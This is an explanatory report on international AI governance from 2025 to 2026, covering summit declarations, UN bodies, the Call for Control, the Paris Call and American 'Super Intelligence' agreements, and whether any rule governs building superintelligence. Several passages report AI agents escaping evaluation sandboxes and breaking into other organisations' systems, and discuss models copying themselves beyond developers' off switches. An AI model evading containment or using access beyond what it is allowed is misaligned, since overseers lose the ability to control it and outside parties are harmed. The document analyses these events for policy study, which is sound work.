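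China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Britain "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but found too little practical clarity on global governance. Britain also thought the statement did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". It signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and denied that it was following the Trump administration.

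Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She added that the government still intended to propose a law on AI. Neither the explanation nor the letter specifies the harder questions, which could include loss of control but could equally mean cyberattacks or military rivalry. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the text.

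Others in Britain disagreed about the refusal for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact warned that it put Britain's reputation for supporting safe AI at risk. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal, partly because its members need more energy than strict environmental promises might allow.

The United States did not immediately give a reason, according to Reuters. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that Vice President Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Macron also favoured cutting red tape, DW reported, but argued that AI needed rules if people were to trust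 it.

Some campaigners also opposed the statement because they thought it was too weak. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Britain's complaint about security partly resembles theirs, while the American complaint was reportedly the opposite. Neither government's refusal to sign is therefore evidence of a position on whether to build superintelligence.

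### New Delhi and the seven pillars

The fourth summit's declaration has seven pillars, called *chakras*, each with a voluntary project or set of guidelines. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) gives the final text.

| Pillar | Voluntary result |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | A charter on spreading AI more widely |
| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI |
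| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI, and a guide to infrastructure |

In most cases, governments only "take note" of these results. The declaration contains none of the words "risk", "harm", "control" or "safety". The passage closest to Bletchley's concerns is in the third pillar, where governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. The declaration does not mention the companies' promise from Seoul, which could count as one such measure.

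At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The New Delhi drafters may not have been working from the earlier sentence, but the same kind of promise now concerned security in general, which can mean little more than protecting a system from hackers, and was no longer described as urgent.

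The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text and has the same paragraph on security. Leaders therefore do not seem to have removed stronger language at the summit itself. The cover page describes the draft as revised, so negotiators may have removed such language earlier, or it may never have been there.

The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The American endorsement is easy to understand, since the text relies on voluntary measures and refers to respect for national sovereignty. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement, because the New Delhi text addresses the hard questions of national security no more fully. Britain may have changed its priorities, or it may have been willing to accept a vague text when the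 United States accepted it too.

The declaration does not assume that superintelligence will be built. Governments wrote that today's choices will shape "the AI-enabled world that future generations will inherit". Such a world could use systems no more capable than those of 2026. All seven projects could continue under a ban on superintelligence. For example, an affordable crop-disease app for farmers does not require an AI that exceeds the best scientists.

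The declarations alone do not show that governments stopped working on severe risks. Each host chose a theme, and a text that dozens of countries can accept is likely to leave out subjects they disagree on. The safety institutes and the scientific report also continued outside the main declarations, at least up to the Paris summit. But the only joint commitments governments made on catastrophic risk at these four summits date from 2023 and 2024.

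### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to encourage trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second priority returns to safety, but in the use of AI rather than its development. The Swiss describe the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments, so they could still add the building of superintelligence to the agenda.

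The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the CERN physics laboratory, to help shape the Geneva summit and win international support for it. In the months before it, Switzerland will hold a series of events called *Road to Geneva*, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society can contribute. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Sponsors may contribute money, but the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political results.

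Some Swiss politicians want more than another declaration. In *Parldigi direkt*, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous chemical and biological substances (Andrey, 2026). He also wants independent bodies to test AI models, because developers now largely test their own. Independent testing would address the weakest part of the Seoul commitments. Andrey reports that members of every parliamentary group have put forward a motion with these aims, and that the government recommends accepting it.

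Andrey wants a decentralised "AI CERN", to which Switzerland would contribute its open-source language model and a supercomputer. He does not propose a ban on superintelligence. His comparison with banking suggests rules that let the most important institutions operate under supervision. Governments could still include a requirement that companies get permission before training a superintelligence.

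António Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and the summit falls about five months before that year ends. Governments could therefore negotiate part of the framework there. Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

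## What the UN resolutions and the leaders' calls of 2026 say

If governments draw up a framework for AI risks within Guterres's year, they can start from several UN resolutions and from two statements that national leaders signed in autumn 2026. None of these texts contains a rule on building superintelligence. The UN resolutions are mainly about sharing the benefits of AI, and they created a scientific panel and an annual conference. The leaders' statements are about keeping control of the most capable models. In the first, the leaders ask governments to consider meeting when AI reaches certain levels of ability. The second commits companies to being able to halt a model during training.

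### The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The American representative mentioned the existential challenges of AI when introducing it, according to the United Nations. The resolution itself lists risks including discrimination, unreliable information, wider gaps between rich and poor countries, and accidents, but it does not mention AI that is more capable than people.

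The resolution covers only non-military AI. It divides a system's life cycle into eleven stages, starting with "pre-design", so it applies long before release. Paragraph 5 comes closest to a ban. In it, the Assembly calls on states, and others where applicable, to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that nobody can run without breaking international human rights law, or that create undue risks for people's enjoyment of their rights.

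Paragraph 5 goes further in one respect than Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe convention, because it asks governments to stop using certain AI systems, while Article 16(4) only requires them to assess whether a ban is needed. A government that thought nobody could run a superintelligence without endangering lives could cite the paragraph as a reason never to switch one on. But the resolution is a recommendation, and the request to stop is limited to use. The drafters used a wider phrase, "throughout the life cycle", in the same paragraph's request to respect human rights, but did not apply it to the request to stop.

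Paragraph 6 does deal with development. It encourages states to promote ways of finding, testing and reducing risks while developers design and build a system, in line with each country's own priorities. A state could follow this advice whether or not it allowed superintelligence.

Most of the other paragraphs are about helping developing countries get access to AI through funding, training and technology transfer. For a country with few data centres and no large AI company, lack of access is probably a more pressing problem than superintelligence. The Assembly promotes only "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, so the resolution does not support a system that a government considers unsafe.

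### A panel that may not prescribe

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact's main practical result on AI was a decision to create a scientific panel and a yearly conference. Governments took another eleven months to agree on how these would work. The Assembly adopted the rules, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

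| Body | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Forty experts assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publish a report each year | The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and others meet for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share good practice | The result is a summary by the two co-chairs, not a text that governments adopt |

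"Non-prescriptive" means that the panel can describe a danger but cannot recommend what governments should do about it. For example, it could report that no known method would reliably control a superintelligence. It could also compare what a ban and a licensing scheme would probably achieve, but it could not advise governments to choose either.

The AI panel can still be useful under this restriction. The UN's climate panel works under a similar one, and its first report helped to prepare the climate treaty of 1992. The AI panel could also judge whether scientists had reached the "broad scientific consensus" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires, because its mandate allows it to describe the science.

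The panel has some of the qualities that such a judge would need. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, so neither American nor Chinese scientists could dominate it. But the panel summarises existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test companies' unreleased models, which matter most here.

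### What the first Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, and that 163 countries sent delegations. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

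By either count, far more governments attended than had been at Bletchley Park, and most of them governed countries with no frontier AI developer. If the decision whether to build superintelligence belongs to everyone it could harm, this gathering was a better place to discuss it than the G7.

The agenda was about subjects other than superintelligence. The programme, which eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, had an hour on the first morning for the scientific panel's annual report, followed by ministers' speeches under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". CADE lists the recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary as gaps in access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation, and the list does not include superintelligence.

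This is roughly what one would expect from the resolution. The Assembly created the Dialogue to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The permitted topics do include "robust human oversight" and the development of safe systems, so a government could raise superintelligence under them. But even if every government had agreed, the discussion would have ended in a summary that the co-chairs wrote under their own names.

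The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, to be held in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and reach "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. A government that wanted a collective decision on superintelligence could propose it as a priority area, but a few determined opponents could probably keep it out because the understandings have to be common. The Assembly may also decide at the review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

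### The panel's warning in September

On 21 September 2026, before its next annual report, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre notes in his response to the General Assembly week. The warning followed incidents that summer in which AI agents got out of their tests.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main incident. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

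None of these agents was a superintelligence, but the incidents matter here because of when they happened. In the July case, the harm came from a company's internal testing, before anyone had sold or released anything to customers. A rule that begins at the point of sale would have come too late. Until then, that objection had been mostly theoretical.

### The Call for Control

On the day of the panel's warning, 22 leaders and ministers published a one-page statement, A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The version from Finland's president remains open for more leaders to endorse. The signatories refer to AI systems getting around safeguards and gaining access to real systems without permission. They make one request each to companies, governments and UN member states.

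The Call says companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Giving evaluators that access would improve on Seoul, where companies only had to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. But pre-deployment testing happens after a system has been built. OpenAI's agents escaped at this stage, so the tests would need much better containment than they had in July, and the Call does not mention containment.

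Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A government with no AI industry could then form its own view of a dangerous project instead of relying on the company's.

The most ambitious request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

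That last phrase links a level of AI ability to collective action by governments. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to identify thresholds for severe risk, but they did not settle what would happen when a model crossed one. Under the Call, governments would meet, so countries such as Kenya and Moldova, whose leaders signed it, could take part in a discussion that the Seoul commitments leave to companies and their home governments.

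### What convening leaves undecided

A meeting is a procedure for discussing a decision. The Call does not specify what the states could decide once they had met, and several earlier steps are also missing:

- who sets the thresholds, and at what level of ability
- who determines that a model has crossed one, and whether its developer has to report it
- whether the developer must pause while governments talk
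- whether they decide by majority or by consensus
- whether the developer's home government can refuse to comply

Suppose governments set a threshold at a model that can do the work of an AI research team without supervision. An American company reports that its model reached that level in an internal test, and the institution calls a meeting. Thirty governments want the company to stop training its next model, but the US government does not. The Call does not indicate whether the thirty could do more than object. Meanwhile, the company could use its new model to develop a successor, which might be ready before the governments reached a decision.

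Under the Call's wording, states would meet after thresholds "are crossed", so it would matter a great deal where the thresholds were set. If the threshold were superintelligence itself, states would be discussing a system that already existed and might no longer be under anyone's control. A much lower threshold would give them time to decide on the next step. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty similarly requires approval long before superintelligence.

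Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a meeting alone may settle little. In 2022 Russia used the treaty's consultation procedure to convene the parties over laboratories in Ukraine, and they reached no consensus on Russia's allegations. Those states already had a ban against which to judge the allegations, while states meeting under the Call would first have to agree on a rule.

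The signatories want UN members only to "explore" this institution. That wording may have been needed to get leaders from five continents to sign. It also means that a government could honour the Call by commissioning a study.

### "AI must remain under human control"

One other sentence in the Call could support a stricter reading. The leaders declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", without the qualifier "as appropriate". A campaigner could argue that nobody may therefore build a superintelligence until somebody knows how to control one. The next sentence requires people to develop and use AI in line with international law, so the leaders were not thinking only of finished products.

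As with the off switches in the OECD principles, nobody has to prove before training that a system will meet this condition, so a company that expected to keep control could begin in good faith. The word "remain" also suggests that the leaders think AI is under control now, although a few lines earlier they described systems getting around safeguards.

The leaders also repeat a warning that development could "outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". Managing risks faster or developing AI more slowly could close such a gap, and all three of the Call's requests take the first approach. On the four questions, the Call covers very capable systems through its thresholds and mentions development, but it sets no rule on building superintelligence. Unlike earlier government declarations, it suggests who might discuss the matter.

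### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the Call, France convened the Security Council to discuss AI and international security. Stanciuc reports that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council had already debated AI several times and had held an informal dialogue on 2 September, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

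Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. He rejected their argument that competition forces them to continue, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies which said they would slow down if they could were able to do so. He also called for frontier AI to be licensed. The panel could not have recommended that in a report, but its members can speak for themselves.

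Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is close to a rule on building, and it places the burden of proof on the developer. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company only has to judge that the remaining risk is below a threshold it chose itself.

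Altman also told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them. An agreement containing his two points would have addressed at least part of the question of whether to build superintelligence. But he made them in a speech, and he did not specify who would examine the evidence or how strong it would have to be. The international action he requested was more modest, mainly common standards for measuring AI's abilities and risks, and faster reporting of incidents.

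Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with what every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify what frontier models can do, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. None of these measures would limit how capable a model may become, but verification would still be useful to people who want such a limit, because governments are unlikely to accept one they cannot check.

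Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was less worried about powerful AI itself than about its "asymmetry", meaning that a few companies or countries have it and everyone else does not. He warned against basing policy on science-fiction imagery and wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. His argument counts against licensing a handful of companies to build the most capable systems, since that would increase the asymmetry, but it counts less against a ban that applies to everyone.

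### How governments replied

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's work when Britain leads the group in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards so that "AI development is safe". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, focused on access, arguing that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warning against dividing the world into rival technological camps, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026).

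Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the most direct answer. He told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" further work on AI, and that they did not justify restricting it through a new structure of global governance. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he was one of the few speakers to use the word "superintelligence".

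In Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he rejects any attempt to create a "globalist" system for controlling "Super Intelligence". His government uses that term for all AI, so he was objecting to global control of ordinary chatbots as much as of anything beyond human ability. But the statement that there is no reason to pause further development sets no upper limit, so it does cover superintelligence. This is in effect permission to build it, from the government whose companies are most likely to need that permission.

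The Security Council is the only body described so far that could, in principle, adopt a decision on superintelligence that binds every UN member. It would have to treat the matter as a threat to international peace. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, and Kratsios's remarks strongly suggest that the United States would. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet", which is a fair description of its position.

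### The demand to limit self-improving AI

Campaigners welcomed the attention but found the proposals too weak. The day after the Council met, Aguirre called for licences that would apply "both pre-development and pre-release". The Call for Control does not include licensing before development. Without it, a regulator can decide whether customers may have a finished model, but not whether the model is built in the first place.

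Aguirre also wanted companies to be liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives, and governments to shut companies out of their markets if they ignored basic safety requirements. Market exclusion would give countries without a frontier developer some leverage. Australia cannot close a laboratory in California, but together with the EU and Canada it could make an unlicensed model much less profitable. The threat would be weaker against a company that planned to use a superintelligence only internally.

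On 28 September Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded to the Call for Control. The title of his statement calls for pressure on AI companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". The Call's thresholds might eventually cover self-improvement, but only after governments had explored, created and equipped an institution. Brakel wanted action on a timescale closer to that of the companies. His demand is more practical than a ban on superintelligence in one respect, because a regulator can already ask whether a company is using AI to build better AI, while nobody can yet inspect a superintelligence. But AI already helps with much ordinary programming, so someone would have to decide which uses count as self-improvement.

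Kratsios had in effect answered such demands before Aguirre and Brakel made them. More sympathetic governments had a chance to reply in Paris six weeks later.

### What the Paris Call adds

The Paris Call, which leaders and company heads signed on 9 November, cites the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control as groundwork. The full text on Government.nl is longer and more technical than the Call for Control, and it goes further on some points and less far on others.

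| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI "must remain under" human control | Loss of control is a risk to evaluate and manage |
| Capability thresholds | States would meet when models cross them | None |
| New international body | Explore creating an institution | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents |
| Outside testing | Mandatory testing, and evaluators with enough access | Independent evaluation, with developers' support "where appropriate" |
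| Halting a model | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to, including during training |
| Self-improving AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Paris Call is plainer about what could go wrong than the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to "unintended issues of control". The Call lists "loss of control" among the risks that arise from growing autonomy or from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating and managing these risks, with shared technical standards and published results. This would help governments recognise a dangerous model, but the Call contains no agreement on what to do with one.

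The text no longer includes the idea of convening states. It contains instead a promise to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would be useful, "and what its scope could be". An incident is something that has already gone wrong, or nearly has. A model that worked perfectly and was more capable than any before it would cross a threshold without being an incident, so the Paris mechanism would not apply to it. The phrase "growing autonomy" is the closest the text comes to Brakel's concern, and the text contains no request to limit the use of AI in building AI.

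### Switches that work during training

In the most important new promise, developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down a model's operations "within their control", even while they are training the model or using it only internally. The text gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples.

This closes the gap in the OECD's principle on override and decommissioning, because a company can no longer wait until after training to add an off switch. Including internal use is just as useful, because a company might keep its most capable model for research and never sell it, and the switch would have to work there too. The events of July made this important in practice.

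The developers promise to be able to stop, but they do not say what would make them do so, and under this text nobody outside the company can order them to. The promise complements the one from Seoul, since a company that has promised to halt at a threshold needs a way of halting. But the Paris Call does not repeat the Seoul promise and only refers to it as earlier work.

The words "within their control" also limit the commitment. This limit is reasonable for openly published models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. But it also excludes a model that has copied itself to outside machines, which is when a switch would matter most. A developer would keep the promise by shutting down its own servers, even if the copy kept running elsewhere.

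A separate passage gives national governments more power than the one on switches. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. If a national regulator required proof of safety before anyone trained a model above a certain ability, a company that had signed would have promised to comply. The Paris Call is therefore compatible with a government forbidding superintelligence, and would add the signatories' political promise to their legal duty to obey. It does not call on any government to set such a standard. Because an authority may recognize a standard instead of establishing its own, it could adopt one that the industry had written.

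Other promises would work mainly after the fact or indirectly. Policy makers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, partly to give companies legal certainty. Clear responsibility may make companies more careful, but compensation would not help after a disaster that left no one able to claim it. Policy makers also commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, to report systemic risks. A government could first learn through such a channel that a company is training a system its own staff consider uncontrollable.

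### The opening words

The Paris Call begins with the signatories reaffirming a shared interest and a "common responsibility" in "building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe, secure, useful and within everyone's reach. It then describes responsible development and adoption as unprecedented drivers of progress. The rest of the document covers evaluation, accountability and information.

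This wording presents the decision to build as already made and leaves open only how to build advanced AI well. To "reaffirm" an interest in building something is to present it as already agreed, and calling it a responsibility makes holding back look like a failure of duty. The phrase "advanced AI" has no upper limit, and several of the companies that signed the text are trying to build systems far beyond those of 2026, so its plain meaning includes superintelligence.

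The leaders list safety with usefulness and wide availability, as a quality the finished product should have. The word "safe" could also be read to exclude a superintelligence that nobody could make safe, but the leaders do not present safety as a condition on building. Such a condition would have to be met before building starts, as in Altman's remarks to the Security Council, and someone would have to check it.

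A better objection is that "advanced" may mean only next year's models. If governments banned superintelligence tomorrow, the opening sentence would still apply to every advanced system the ban allowed. The sentence is therefore firm evidence that the signatories take the building of ever more advanced AI for granted, but weaker evidence that they have superintelligence in mind. If they had written that any advanced AI they allow must be safe, they would have called for the same qualities while leaving open whether to build it.

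## Agreements that use the words "super intelligence"

The word "advanced" in the Paris Call may or may not include superintelligence. Four other agreements from autumn 2026 contain the words "super intelligence", or American officials use those words to describe them. The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, and none of the four agreements sets a rule on building superintelligence.

### The executive order of 29 September

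An executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made the American usage official. In the main clause, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), President Trump directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Officials must also not "acknowledge the usage" of the older terms "in any applicable setting". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

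The order defines "Super Intelligence" by using the definition of AI in an existing American law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". A federal agency's spam filter therefore counts as "Super Intelligence", and a law that applied to AI in August still applies to the same systems.

The order's definition shows that the order is not about AI beyond human ability, but someone who read only one passage from Trump's reasons for it could think it was. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that passage, in which he describes the abilities of frontier systems as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

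The OECD removed the phrase "human-defined objectives" from its own definition in 2023, but the American law still contains it. Under that wording, a superintelligence that had developed goals nobody gave it would arguably fall outside the official meaning of "Super Intelligence". A court would probably avoid that result by pointing to the objectives its developers set in training.

The legal meaning may change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The deadline was 28 November, but on 6 December Giella still gave the old definition. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicts that Congress will use the term only for a model that "is close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". That would bring the legal meaning much closer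 to the ordinary one.

Journalists add to the confusion by printing the official term, "super intelligence", as the ordinary word "superintelligence". Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes talks on "superintelligence", and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, inserts the same word after an American official's "SI". A reader can usually recover the meaning of an official American text by replacing the term with "AI". This doesn't work for campaigners such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who presumably did not mean all AI when he called in early December for Congress to ban superintelligence.

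| Agreement | Parties | Public text | Result of the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | A separate statement from each government | General coverage of AI; no rule on building |
| Shenzhen understanding | United States and China | An American official's spoken account | Military use only; no rule on building |
| Kyoto Vision | United States and 16 other countries | A declaration, which the White House has summarised | Use in science; no rule on building |
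| White House Accord | President Trump and six companies | Yes, on Truth Social | Covers training; no rule on building |

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Each government then published its own account. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

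The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the US and China would discuss the dangers and advantages of "SI". China's State Council published nearly the same sentence the next day, but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and wrote "AI" throughout. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". If so, the State Council did not follow the agreement in its English text. The Chinese wording is the best evidence of what the dialogue covers, because the American fact sheet came out four days before the executive order defined "super intelligence".

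The dialogue therefore covers superintelligence only as one kind of AI. The two governments did not mention development or training in their announcements. Their promise to exchange views sets no rule on building superintelligence and gives no one the authority to decide whether to build it.

The United States and China also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

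The channel could still matter if a developer lost control of an AI system. Suppose an American company's experimental agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack unless Washington warned it, and after a warning the two governments could work together to shut the agents down. But the channel would be used only after somebody had built the system and it had caused trouble.

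### The November exchange

The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council wrote "in November 2026". It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The leaders met on 19 November and discussed military AI. But *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the results published by AsiaOne, does not mention a session of the dialogue. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session, or officials may have met without much publicity.

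The word "next" implies an earlier exchange, probably the pre-summit talks between the two countries' economic and trade teams, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described the understanding on military AI to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. The exact terms are uncertain because AsiaOne cites no joint text and Bessent's descriptions differ. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first description might cover a drone's choice of route, but the second might cover only the decision to attack.

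In the official sense of "SI", the understanding also covers ordinary software for choosing targets. It would still apply to such software if governments banned superintelligence, so it does not depend on superintelligence being built. If "SI" had its ordinary meaning here, the statement would mean that both governments expected their armed forces to use superintelligence and had agreed only to supervise it.

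The understanding limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict AI development. Either country could build a superintelligence and still keep the promise by having an officer approve the system's military decisions, even though that approval might not mean much if the system understood the battle far better than any human.

### The Kyoto Vision

Science ministers endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at an annual forum in Japan in early October. Kratsios led the initiative. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes the declaration from the White House's announcement and lists the countries that joined the United States:

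- Argentina and Chile
- Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom
- Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Korea
- New Zealand
- the United Arab Emirates

The declaration has three parts. In the first, governments back new ways of funding research, such as prizes, rapid grants and longer awards. In the second, ministers promise to give researchers more access to "Super Intelligence" tools, data, computing power and laboratories, and encourage scientists to make the tools part of their normal work. The third covers training and support for young scientists.

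The ministers, from seventeen governments, also recognised that "Super Intelligence" is already speeding up research. They were describing the AI that scientists had in 2026, not superintelligence in the ordinary sense. A biologist in Santiago who gets time on a better model for predicting protein shapes would benefit from the Kyoto Vision, and would benefit just as much if superintelligence were banned.

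The declaration comes closest to the question of whether to build superintelligence in its aim of "autonomous experimentation at scale", in which AI systems would plan and run experiments with little supervision. In chemistry this could produce new materials. In AI research it could produce more capable AI and begin the recursive self-improvement that campaigners want governments to limit. IANS mentions no exception for AI research. This is weak evidence of support for self-improving AI, since the ministers were discussing science in general, but a government that wanted to restrict it would find little help in the declaration.

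### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the executive order. The other signatories were the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is a set of voluntary company commitments that one government arranged, so it is not an international agreement, though its signatories represent several of the companies most likely to build superintelligence. Trump published the one-page text and a page of signatures on his social network, Truth Social.

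According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company makes sure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
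3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord covers both the training and release of "frontier models", a term that would include a superintelligence. The outside auditor improves on the Seoul commitments, which allowed a company to report that no outsiders took part. But the auditor examines a company's controls, and even a company with excellent controls could be building a system that no controls could contain.

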